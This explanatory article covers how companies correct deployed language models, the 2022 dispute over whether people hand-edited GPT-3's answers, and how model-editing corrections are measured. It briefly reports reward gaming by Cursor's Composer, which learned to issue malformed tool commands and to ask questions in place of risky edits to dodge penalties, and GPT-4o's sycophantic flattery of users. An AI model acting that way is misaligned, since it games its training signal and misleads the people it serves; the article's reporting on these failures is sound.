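# Correcting deployed language models: patched answers and general learning

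## How is a language model corrected after release?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train these models on enormous amounts of writing and then release them to the public. Users soon find questions that a model answers badly. A correction is any change that a developer makes to a released system because someone found a bad output. Some corrections affect little beyond the question that prompted them, while others improve a whole class of answers, including answers to questions nobody has asked yet. It can be hard for people outside the company to tell which kind it has made, because the original question gets a good answer either way.

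ChatGPT used to say that "strawberry" has two "r"s, a well-known error that one user reported on OpenAI's forum as *Incorrect count of 'r' characters in the word "strawberry"*. On April 28, 2026, ChatGPT's official account on X announced that "at long last" it could get this right. Users replied with "cranberry", which also has three. 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* reports that ChatGPT repeatedly answered one. When a TechRadar editor tried both words for *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple … test* (2026), ChatGPT answered three for "strawberry" but two for "cranberry". Both outlets suspected that OpenAI had hard-coded the answer, or stored the right reply to that particular question. Neither had evidence from inside the company, and training on many copies of the famous question might well produce the same pattern. The case leaves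 open how much a corrected model has learned beyond the answer that was fixed.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion of them. An ordinary conversation does not change the weights. When ChatGPT acknowledged its cranberry mistake in a reply to the TechRadar editor, that reply became part of the conversation's text, but the weights stayed the same.

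To answer a question, the system first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Those numbers contain much more information about meaning than about spelling, which is why counting letters is surprisingly hard for a model. The model then computes a score for every token that could come next. The system converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token at random according to them, a step called sampling. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

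A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If a system is choosing between two tokens with scores of 2 and 1, it picks the first about 88% of the time at temperature 0.5, about 73% at temperature 1, and about 62% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 it always picks the higher-scoring token, so in principle the same question should always get the same answer.

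A language model often gives different replies to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different replies. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The replies differed because computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition slightly changes the total. A busy server processes many users' requests together, and the size of that group affects the order. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the reply. The engineers rewrote the relevant code to fix the order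 and got 1,000 identical replies, but in a separate speed test the new version took 42 seconds on a job that normally takes 26.

Companies also add variation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tests candidate models on a small share of ChatGPT users before launch. Two people who ask the same question may therefore be using different weights. These sources of variation make it harder to check whether a model has been corrected. If a model gets a question wrong 60% of the time, a user who complains on Monday has a 40% chance of seeing the right answer on Tuesday even if nobody has changed anything.

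### From a complaint to a fix

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually full account of one fault and its repair. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff began counting its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look alarming at the time.

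The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, so staff looked at where they appeared. "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which suggested that its training was responsible. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores the model's own outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The training for Nerdy included a reward signal (a scoring rule) meant to encourage a playful style. Staff compared outputs for the same task with and without creature words, and found that the rule tended to score the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The habit had also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's outputs as training examples helped it spread.

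OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward signal responsible and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5's training had already begun, so staff added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A system prompt, which OpenAI also calls a developer prompt, is text that the developer places before the user's message. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, which lets the habit return because the instruction suppressed it without changing the model's weights.

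### Where the fix can go

Besides changing the prompt or the reward, a developer can add an output filter, which is separate software that checks the model's text and blocks or replaces it before the user sees it. The filter leaves the model's weights unchanged. A hard-coded reply to the strawberry question would work similarly. Software would recognise the question and return a saved answer from a lookup table, without working the answer out.

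A stored memory is more flexible. *Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) describes one for a model that writes step-by-step plans. The model's plan for seeing an alligator allowed "drive to the zoo" and "get in car" to happen in either order, and a user responded, "Get in a car before driving". The system stored that advice with the faulty plan. When a later plan is similar enough, a second model, the corrector, uses the old advice to edit it. The original model's weights don't change. Tandon and colleagues call the memory a growing lookup table, though it holds advice rather than finished answers. They used 1,542 examples from crowdworkers to train and test the corrector.

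Outsiders can most easily see corrections in system prompts, because Anthropic publishes many of its own. The 2025 prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.7 included an instruction to number each letter before giving a count. It applied to every word, so it was broader than a saved answer for "strawberry". The prompt for the next model, Claude Sonnet 4, did not contain the instruction, probably because training had made it unnecessary. Willison, a programmer who tracks these prompts, offers the same explanation for an instruction that Anthropic dropped with Claude Opus 4.7.

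The 2026 system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 tells the model to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, calls this a "hot fix" and guesses that the habit was hard to train out or that someone reported it too late. Prompts can also supply facts newer than the model's training data. Willison quotes a notice in Claude Opus 5's prompt about the suspension of two other Claude models in June 2026, after Opus 5's training data ended.

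A company can add or remove a prompt correction without changing the model's name. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that Anthropic had updated the prompt for Claude Opus 4 twice under the same version number, and that it has not published important parts of Claude's instructions. Anthropic's prompt updates apply only to its own website and apps. Other developers' software, which reaches Claude through Anthropic's paid API, uses the same weights without the correction.

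The remaining methods change the model's weights. In a weight edit, a researcher specifies a new fact or behaviour and an algorithm calculates a small change to chosen weights. The technique comes from academic research, and OpenAI does not mention it in its accounts of the goblins or of sycophancy. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. It can take far less computing than the original training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that fine-tuning GPT-3 on written examples took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, a unit of computing work, compared with 3,640 for the original training. The most thorough correction is to repair the reward or data that caused a fault, but someone must first find the cause, and the repair reaches users only with newly trained weights.

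| Place | Who writes what | When it takes effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Engineers write a rule, or train a small model to spot bad text | As soon as the rule goes live | Little computing; good answers wrongly blocked |
| Stored memory | A user or employee writes advice or an answer | At the next similar question | A search on every request; poor matches |
| System prompt | The developer's staff write an instruction or a fact | Within hours | Extra text to process in every conversation |
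| Weight edit | A researcher specifies the change and an algorithm calculates it | Minutes to calculate, then testing and release | Possible damage to other answers |
| Fine-tuning | People or existing models write example answers | After a training run and tests | Writing the examples; moderate computing |
| Reward or data | Researchers change a scoring rule or remove examples | From hours to a whole model generation | Finding the cause; retraining |

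Developers often apply a quick fix while they prepare a slower one. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and recognised the problem by Sunday. Staff changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

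### The InstructGPT pipeline of 2022

The training methods in that table largely go back to InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues made from GPT-3. GPT-3 could continue a text, but it often failed to do what a user asked. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. Most of the prompts came from customers experimenting with earlier models on OpenAI's website, and the contractors wrote others. The accusation later in 2022 that people were rewriting GPT-3's answers by hand was about contractors of this kind.

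In the first of three steps, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 training prompts.

Second, contractors ranked outputs that the models had produced, between four and nine for each prompt, over about 33,000 training prompts. A ranking of $K$ outputs contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so nine outputs give 36 comparisons. The researchers used these to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and produces a single score $r(x, y)$. For a pair in which the contractor preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, training reduces the quantity

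$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity is small when the preferred answer scores much higher and large when the order is wrong.

The third step was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 further prompts, for which nobody wrote or ranked answers. The model produced an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from the version produced in the first step. This was needed because the reward model is only an approximation, and a model trained too hard to raise its score will end up producing answers that score well because of the reward model's errors.

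The third step lets a contractor's judgment affect answers the contractor never saw. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training, and their labelers preferred the largest version to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Unwanted habits can spread the same way. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility. The problem looks a lot like the goblins, which appeared four years later.

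### How developers use feedback now

OpenAI's 2025 account of ChatGPT updates describes the same basic sequence with more varied inputs. The company fine-tunes the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then runs reinforcement learning with many reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The sycophantic update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company launched the update after good results from automated tests and a trial with real users, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

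Anthropic also collects user feedback through a thumbs-down button. In its prompts for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, it instructed the model to tell dissatisfied users that it could not learn from the current conversation, and to point them to the button.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has greatly shortened the cycle of release, feedback and retraining. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company trains Composer, its coding model, on the reactions of paying customers. Software records what users do after each response, such as whether they keep the model's edit or send an annoyed follow-up, and converts this into rewards. Cursor gathers billions of tokens of these interactions, adjusts all the model's weights, runs tests to catch regressions and releases the result, as often as every five hours. In one comparison between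 versions, edits that users kept rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. For Tab, its autocomplete model, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the next batch of data. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Nobody in this loop writes a better answer to the request that went wrong. Jackson and colleagues call the signal noisy and say progress takes large batches, so one user's complaint can hardly have much effect. The rewards also have gaps. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued a malformed command to one of its tools. Those attempts could never earn a bad score, so training favoured malformed commands on tasks that Composer was likely to fail. Staff fixed this by counting them as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because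 the reward could not penalise code it had not written. Staff noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward again.

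## Did people rewrite GPT-3's answers by hand in 2022?

People almost certainly didn't rewrite GPT-3's answers by hand in 2022. In March of that year Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, wrote that OpenAI was using contractors to clean up GPT-3's bad answers by hand, apparently overnight in some cases. OpenAI denied it, and Smith took the claim back. The changes he saw were real and looked a lot like editing, but he had probably used different versions of the model on consecutive days.

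### Smith's questions

Smith (2022), in *Chatbots*, argued that GPT-3 produced statistically likely text without understanding it. He asked it four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. It answered yes twice, no once, and once "That depends. Do you have a TV?" He also asked why Donald Trump's use of the word "great" in tweets was correlated with the temperature in Pyongyang three days later. The sensible answer is that there is no reason, but he got eight silly replies, including one about the prices of corn and krill.

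In March a student sent Smith OpenAI's description of InstructGPT, which mentions the roughly 40 contractors who supplied its training data. He concluded that their job was to fix GPT-3's answers, so he asked his earlier questions again to see whether those answers had been fixed. *The AI Illusion*, in Mind Matters, reports the results. On March 18 GPT-3 gave the same sensible "no" to the staircase question twice. It answered the Pyongyang question with "There is no known reason for this correlation" every time.

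Smith then made up new questions. When he asked whether it was easier to catch a banana or an angry cat, GPT-3 replied, "Bananas are much smaller than cats, making them easier to catch." When he replaced the banana with a box, GPT-3 replied that boxes were easier to catch because they were larger. It gave evasive replies to other questions, such as answering that whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat depended on the situation.

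Smith told one of his sons that the contractors would probably fix these answers soon. The next day, all seven of the new questions he had listed got better answers. In the new answers, the cat was harder to catch because it was "much more agile than a banana", and the campfire needed a match. But when he asked whether a box or a match was better for starting a fire, he got an evasive answer again. Smith took this as confirmation that people had corrected the answers only to questions he had already asked. A patch is a correction of this kind, which changes the answers to the corrected question and near-copies of it but little else.

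Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, repeated the accusation on his blog, under a title about OpenAI hiring "an army of humans". Several readers objected, including a former OpenAI employee who had worked on GPT-3. A company spokesperson told Katyanna Quach, a reporter for The Register, "OpenAI does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". Smith replied on the blog that he had been mistaken, though he still couldn't explain the overnight change. Gelman added a correction, called his post misleading and gave it a milder title about "interesting questions", but the article on Mind Matters has no correction.

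The spokesperson denied only that people edited the model's replies. The denial doesn't cover the example answers that contractors wrote for training, which OpenAI had already disclosed. Because the denial comes from the company under suspicion, it helps that outsiders could test the other explanations themselves.

### Could it have been chance?

Because of sampling, the same model can give a bad answer one day and a good one the next. One of Gelman's readers asked GPT-3 the campfire question four times. It chose the match three times, and the fourth time it accepted either a match or a bat.

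The staircase question is weak evidence of any change. Smith got one right answer out of four in January and two out of two in March. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for very small samples, takes the totals as given: six answers, three of them right. If the date made no difference, any two of the six were equally likely to be the March answers. There are 15 possible pairs, and in three of them both answers are right, so the probability of a result this lopsided in March's favour is

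$$\frac{\binom{3}{2}}{\binom{6}{2}} = \frac{3}{15} = 0.2$$

Chance alone would do this one time in five.

The Pyongyang question is better evidence. All eight of the January answers were bad, and all of the March answers were good. Smith did not say how many times he asked in March, but even if it was only twice, the same test gives 1/45, or about 0.02. He chose which questions to publish, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, but something had probably changed since January. The January replies read like those of a GPT-3 without InstructGPT's training, which taught the model to treat a question as something to answer. If that training was what changed, contractors did improve the answers Smith got, but they did so by writing and ranking answers to other people's prompts.

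Chance is an even worse explanation for the overnight changes. Smith said that he had repeated some questions on both days and got no variation within either day. When asked whether to use random numbers to grade students, GPT-3 always gave an evasive answer on March 18 and always gave a clear no on March 19. If an unchanged model gives the evasive answer with probability $p$ and the clear one otherwise, the probability of three evasive answers followed by three clear ones is $p^3(1-p)^3$, which is at most 1/64 for any $p$. With more repeats, that maximum would be even smaller.

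### Two models on two days

One of Gelman's commenters tried Smith's prompts on two versions of the model, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. The answers from March 18 matched the older version, and those from March 19 matched the newer one. The commenter wrote that 001 usually hedged more and 002 was usually smarter. Anyone with an account could repeat this check, with the temperature set to 0 to remove most of the randomness.

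The dates are consistent with a change of model. OpenAI introduced text-davinci-002 together with new features for inserting and editing text, and Analytics India Magazine dates that announcement to March 15, three days before Smith wrote his new questions. A change of model also explains why all seven answers improved on the same night. Otherwise, a contractor would have had to find every one of them.

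Nobody established how Smith came to switch models. He may have picked the new one from a menu, or the website may have changed its default. He also reported a third answer to the grading question on March 28, which again said that there was no one answer and suggested considering whether random numbers "would be fair to all students". Two versions of the model don't explain a third answer, although a different setting or a small change in the prompt could. The third answer is even harder to explain if people were writing the replies, because someone would have had to replace a clear no with a worse reply.

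In April another contributor to the same site asked GPT-3 who was answering. Mind Matters' *Soylent AI is…people!* (2022) reproduces the conversation, which took place in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out models, where text-davinci-002 was the default. The model replied that humans were answering. Over dozens of further questions, it described them as an unpaid team who chose from pre-written responses and had lied.

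The writer found this convincing, but a language model can produce a fluent confession without any humans behind it. It generates a plausible continuation of the text, and a question like "Are you humans well paid to answer these questions?" implies that humans are there. The replies also contradicted each other. GPT-3 replied "We will not respond" when the writer typed only question marks.

### Why the same answer kept coming back

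Smith knew that GPT-3 chose its words at random, so a sentence repeated word for word looked scripted to him. But random choice produces varied answers only if the model gives several words a reasonable chance. If the model gives each token of a 20-token answer a probability of 0.9, a second attempt will reproduce the whole answer about 12% of the time. At 0.99 per token, it will do so about 82% of the time. So repeated answers show that the model's probabilities have become very concentrated (or that the temperature is low), and training can concentrate them without anyone having written the answer.

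Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *"Correct answers" from the psychology of artificial intelligence*, found an extreme case by accident. They gave 14 psychology studies to text-davinci-003, the next model in the series, with about 1,000 separate runs of each at a temperature of 1.0. They couldn't do the planned analysis for six of the studies because at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a key question. They called this the "correct answer" effect, although many of the questions had no correct answer. When asked about its politics, the model chose the most conservative option in 1,026 of 1,030 runs. When the options were listed in reverse order, it gave a liberal answer in 99.3% of runs. It seems unlikely that a person wrote those answers in on purpose.

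This is only indirect evidence about Smith's replies. A choice from a list takes very few tokens, so it is easier to repeat than a full sentence. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI also trained the two models differently. It used reinforcement learning for text-davinci-003, and fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human-written answers and highly rated model answers.

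*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post by a researcher who writes as janus, covers text-davinci-002. When janus asked the model "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1, it gave very similar replies explaining that there was no one answer, while the original GPT-3 gave varied ones. The probability of text-davinci-002's chosen token was often above 99%. When janus changed words in the middle of a reply and let the model continue, it usually returned to the same ending, that each individual must decide whether bugs are real.

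Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and raising it to 1.9 soon produced nonsense. The effect extended to requests for a random number between 0 and 100, where text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while the original model chose fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

The post makes these stock replies look slightly more dominant than they were. A reader who repeated the bug question found that the reply began with "Yes" about 38% of the time and with "There", the first word of the evasive version, about 36%. After either of these first words, the rest of the reply was much more predictable.

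Janus at first attributed the effect to reinforcement learning, then added a correction after learning that text-davinci-002 had probably not been trained with it. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that the effect was stronger in text-davinci-002 than in models that were. The effect also appears in models newer than GPT-3. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) tested versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and found that training them to follow instructions made them worse at producing random numbers and that they chose 7 too often, as people do.

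Evasive stock replies may still come partly from human writers. Janus first guessed that contractors had written tactful answers to controversial questions and that the model had learned to use the same formula for anything that looked similar. This would explain why the model answered a question about campfires with "There is no definitive answer." Janus later doubted that this was the whole explanation, because the model also kept giving the same endings to odd kinds of fiction that its instruction training had probably never included.

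### Could OpenAI have trained on Smith's questions?

OpenAI might instead have noticed Smith's bad results and fine-tuned the model on better answers. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, explained in the comments on Gelman's post how this could work cheaply and still improve answers to other questions.

On his account, GPT-3 has many possible ways to continue a prompt, and a good one often scores just below the top one, so fine-tuning only needs to change their order. For example, if a bad answer has a score of 2 and a good one has a score of 1, the model picks the good one about 27% of the time at temperature 1. Raising the good answer's score to 3 increases this to 73%. A developer can do this by training a small set of added weights, called adapter layers, and leaving the original weights unchanged.

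Gwern thought the model would be unlikely just to memorise the examples, because it mostly learns to rank answers it could already produce. A few corrected answers might therefore help with many other questions. He could imagine OpenAI making such corrections every week or even every day, and perhaps someone there trying Smith's own prompts, and he saw that as a good thing.

Gwern was describing what OpenAI could have done, and the dates make it an unlikely explanation for the overnight changes. Text-davinci-002 came out before Smith wrote the seven questions, so its original training could not have included them. OpenAI would have had to replace the model's weights on the night of March 18 and keep the same name. Gwern pointed out that OpenAI's documentation allowed for such changes, but nobody has produced evidence of one that night. The commenter's comparison also showed that the 001 model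 kept giving the hedging answers from March 18.

Training on older questions is harder to rule out. In a reply under *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities*, OpenAI said that text-davinci-002 had learned from data as recent as June 2021. That data is too old to include Smith's January article, but it could include GPT-3 failures that critics published in 2020. OpenAI's contractors also answered customer prompts, some of which could have come from people trying questions that GPT-3 had famously failed.

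A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum, varied one of Smith's questions to test whether the answer had been rewritten by hand. Smith had asked whether grape juice tastes better with sour milk and got a clear no on March 19. Text-davinci-002 repeatedly gave the commenter exactly the same answer, even at the highest temperature. The answer was still no with sour cream instead of sour milk, but for sour cream in wine, it was that this depended on personal preference. When the commenter asked whether to add sour milk to grape juice "in order to improve taste", the answer was that this was unnecessary but could make a "tart and refreshing drink".

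The commenter concluded that humans had supplied some of the answers directly, because a proper correction would have carried over to the new wordings. Testing new wordings is the right approach, but three variants are too few to settle the question. With one success in three, the usual 95% interval for the true success rate runs from under 1% to about 91%. The variants also changed more than the name of an ingredient, since asking whether you should add something invites advice, while asking about its taste doesn't. And text-davinci-002 gave evasive answers about whether bugs are real, so uneven performance on silly questions isn't a sign that someone had corrected one of them.

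### The old failures, tried again

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published some of GPT-3's best-known failures. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists the results of 157 tests, most of them the same prompts at two different settings. They designed the prompts to be difficult and described some of the failures in MIT Technology Review. If OpenAI was paying people to fix embarrassing answers, these would have been obvious ones to fix.

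The blogger Scott Alexander tried some of Marcus's prompts on a newer GPT-3. In *My Bet* (2022), he reports that it passed four of six prompts that the 2020 version had failed, with half credit for a fifth. He also retried nine prompts that had defeated GPT-2, the previous model, and the newer GPT-3 passed between five and seven. To check whether OpenAI had added Marcus's prompts by hand, he tried a similar example for each of those nine. He concluded that it had not, but he did not publish the similar examples, so readers can't judge how different they were.

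In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) ran 80 of their examples through text-davinci-002. They counted 40 successes (50%), compared with 71 out of 157 (45%) in 2020. Clear failures fell from 45% to 40%. With samples of this size, chance alone typically moves the success rate by about seven points, so a five-point gain is very little evidence of improvement. Davis and Marcus did find that the new model gave fewer bizarre answers and varied less from one attempt to the next.

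They also found new mistakes. In 2020 GPT-3 had correctly worked out that if two of six frogs leave a log and three more join, there are seven. In 2022 it answered five. Alexander could not have noticed such declines because he had retested only prompts that had failed before. His method would show some improvement even in a model that hadn't changed, since a prompt that fails once by bad luck will often succeed on a second try.

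Davis and Marcus do not discuss whether their examples were in the new model's training data, but Marcus did in a separate reply to Alexander, *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He wrote that OpenAI might have added specific examples "for all we know", because it kept its training data secret. That is a fair point about what outsiders could know. But training on the published articles alone would not obviously have helped the model, since they printed GPT-3's bad continuations, not good ones to copy.

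The wording of the answers is more informative. Smith had also retried two of the Marcus and Davis prompts in March, so three groups tested some of the same prompts within a few months.

| Prompt | GPT-3 in 2020 | Smith | Alexander | Davis and Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dining table is wider than the doorway | Saw the door in half | Serve dinner in the dining room | Take the legs off the table | Turn the table sideways |
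| Someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette | The cigarette kept falling on the floor | The lemonade tasted even worse | Ash made the lemonade more bitter | Ashes got into the lemonade |
| A lawyer's suit is stained but his bathing suit is clean | Wear the bathing suit to court | Not tested | Wear it, and apologise to the court | Wear it, and explain the emergency |

The table and lemonade prompts each got three different good answers, whereas a lookup table would have returned the same saved answer each time. Training on a corrected example could also produce that variety, so it doesn't rule out that the model had seen the prompts. The replies to the lawyer prompt were much more alike. The first 15 words of Alexander's reply and Davis and Marcus's reply were the same, except that one had "court attire" and the other "attire for court". But both replies accepted the bathing suit, and Davis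 and Marcus marked theirs as a failure, partly because it suggested that a court might allow one in hot weather.

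## What makes a correction general rather than a patch?

A correction is general if it also improves the answers to new questions that call for the same knowledge or skill. The LessWrong commenter who swapped sour milk for sour cream was looking for this kind of improvement, but nobody had decided in advance which questions a proper correction should change. Researchers who study how to update facts in language models have faced the same problem, and much of their approach also works for other kinds of correction.

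### Inside and outside the intended scope

The corrected inputs are the questions that someone complained about and the developer worked on. They belong to a larger set, the intended scope, which contains every input whose answer the correction should change. A patch leaves most answers in that scope unchanged, while a general correction improves answers across it. An overbroad correction also changes answers outside the scope.

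Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, illustrate the scope of a correction with one that made Boris Johnson the UK's prime minister. It should change the answer to any rewording of "Who is the UK PM?" It should also affect the answers to "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" (the UK) and "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM" (false). They call the last two hard in-scope inputs, because the model has to reason from the correction to answer them. Hard out-of-scope inputs look related to the correction but should keep their old answers. For example, correcting the class of one US Navy ship, the USS Lawrence, should not change the model's answer about the USS Sumner.

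Mitchell and colleagues note that the correct scope of a correction may be unknown or ambiguous. The strawberry correction could be meant to cover that one word, all letter counting, or every task that depends on spelling. A change that fully succeeds on the narrowest reading could still be a patch on the widest, so a fair test has to state the scope before anyone sees the results.

### Four measures and their gaps

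Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, give formulas for four measures of a correction. In slightly simplified notation, let $f$ be the model before the correction, $f'$ the model after it, and $y(x)$ the answer that the corrected model should give to question $x$. $C$ is the set of corrected questions, $N$ contains rewordings of them, $P$ contains questions whose answers follow from the correction, and $O$ contains questions outside the scope. Each measure is the share of questions in one set that meet a condition:

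$$\begin{aligned}
\text{reliability} &= \Pr_{x \in C}\,[\,f'(x) = y(x)\,]\\
\text{generality} &= \Pr_{x \in N}\,[\,f'(x) = y(x)\,]\\
\text{portability} &= \Pr_{x \in P}\,[\,f'(x) = y(x)\,]\\
\text{locality} &= \Pr_{x \in O}\,[\,f'(x) = f(x)\,]
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose a researcher changes a model's answer to "Where did Watts Humphrey go to university?" from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. The researcher could then test portability by asking which city Humphrey lived in as a student, and the model should answer Ann Arbor.

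Yao and colleagues tested several methods on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. The table gives four of their results as percentages. The portability column covers questions like the one about Ann Arbor, which come from a different dataset.

| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning selected layers (FT-L) | 99.9 | 97.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
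| Storing corrections for a second model to use (SERAC) | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 5.5 |
| Putting the new fact in the prompt (IKE) | 99.6 | 72.7 | 35.6 | 55.4 |
| Predicting a change to the weights (KE) | 13.4 | 11.0 | 94.4 | Not reported |

FT-L scores almost perfectly on reliability and generality, but it changed about 99% of the answers that should have stayed the same. SERAC scores excellently on the other tests but poorly on portability. KE has high locality mainly because it changed so little, since a correction with no effect would score 100% on that measure.

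The way researchers score reliability can greatly inflate it. In a common procedure called teacher forcing, the test software checks whether the model predicts each token of the correct answer when given the correct tokens before it, so an early mistake doesn't affect later predictions. The software also stops at the length of the correct answer, so it ignores anything the model would have added. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied six editing methods to real questions that three open models had answered wrongly. Average reliability was about 96% with the usual scoring, but 39% when the models wrote their own answers and another model judged them. Some edited models gave the right answer and then added false statements.

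Generality has a different weakness. All the rewordings have the same correct answer, so a model could score full marks by giving that answer whenever the subject's name appears. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* by adding a "not". After an edit that changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods they tried failed badly on negated questions. Rewordings also tend to keep the subject's name. When Yao and colleagues replaced it with an alias or synonym, SERAC's accuracy was only 18%.

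Measured locality depends on what the tester compares the new answer with. The formula uses the model's own earlier answer, but many tests use a reference answer from a dataset. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 2,000 questions from such tests to an unedited version of Llama 3. Only about 33% of its answers agreed with the reference, and only about 0.5% of those matched its exact wording. Teacher forcing, which supplies the earlier reference tokens as the model predicts each next one, overstated agreement instead. On questions where the model disagreed with the reference, it still predicted 37.6% of the reference tokens, because some are easy to guess from the ones before, such as "Institute of Technology" after "Massachusetts". Liu, Xu and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities before and after the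 edit. This also detects changes too small to alter the answer, but no test can cover everything outside the edit's scope.

A low portability score is hard to interpret, because the model has to combine the corrected fact with a second one. Yao and colleagues left out questions where the model did not know the second fact, but the model could still fail because of poor reasoning rather than the correction. The format also matters, since edited models can do much better on such questions in an ordinary chat than when completing a sentence.

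The scoring rule can change which method ranks first. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) compared four methods on GPT-J using the same dataset. MEMIT ranked first when they tested whether the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and last when they tested whether the model would produce each token of the new answer.

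### Measuring how far a correction carries over

These measures were designed for facts, and rewordings are a weak test of a skill. Someone who wants to know whether a model has learned to count letters should give it new words. A simple way to summarise the result is the carry-over, which compares the improvement on fresh questions with the improvement on the corrected ones:

$$\text{carry-over} = \frac{\text{gain on fresh questions}}{\text{gain on corrected questions}}$$

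In an invented example, a tester asks a model 20 publicised letter-counting questions and 100 new ones of similar difficulty, before and after each of two possible corrections.

| | 20 publicised questions | 100 fresh questions | Gains, in points | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 10% | 12% | | |
| After a patch | 100% | 21% | 90 and 9 | 0.10 |
| After a general correction | 95% | 92% | 85 and 80 | 0.94 |

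The patch does better on the publicised questions. Anyone who retried only those would choose the wrong correction.

With 100 fresh questions, the patch's gain of 9 points has a 95% interval from about −1 to 19, if we treat the two tests as separate samples. Its carry-over could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 0.2, and the general correction's from about 0.84 to 1.04. The test is precise enough to tell the two apart, but not to show that the patch taught the model anything.

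The ratio can mislead. As with Alexander's retests, some of the original failures may have been bad luck, so the tester must ask the publicised questions again before the fix. The model's score on the fresh questions also needs room to rise. If the model already got 90% of them right, even perfect learning would add only 10 points, and the carry-over after a 90-point gain on the corrected questions would be 0.11. If the score on the corrected questions barely rose, the ratio means very little. The ratio also does not measure anything outside the scope, so a tester should report locality alongside it.

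### Why there is no sharp boundary

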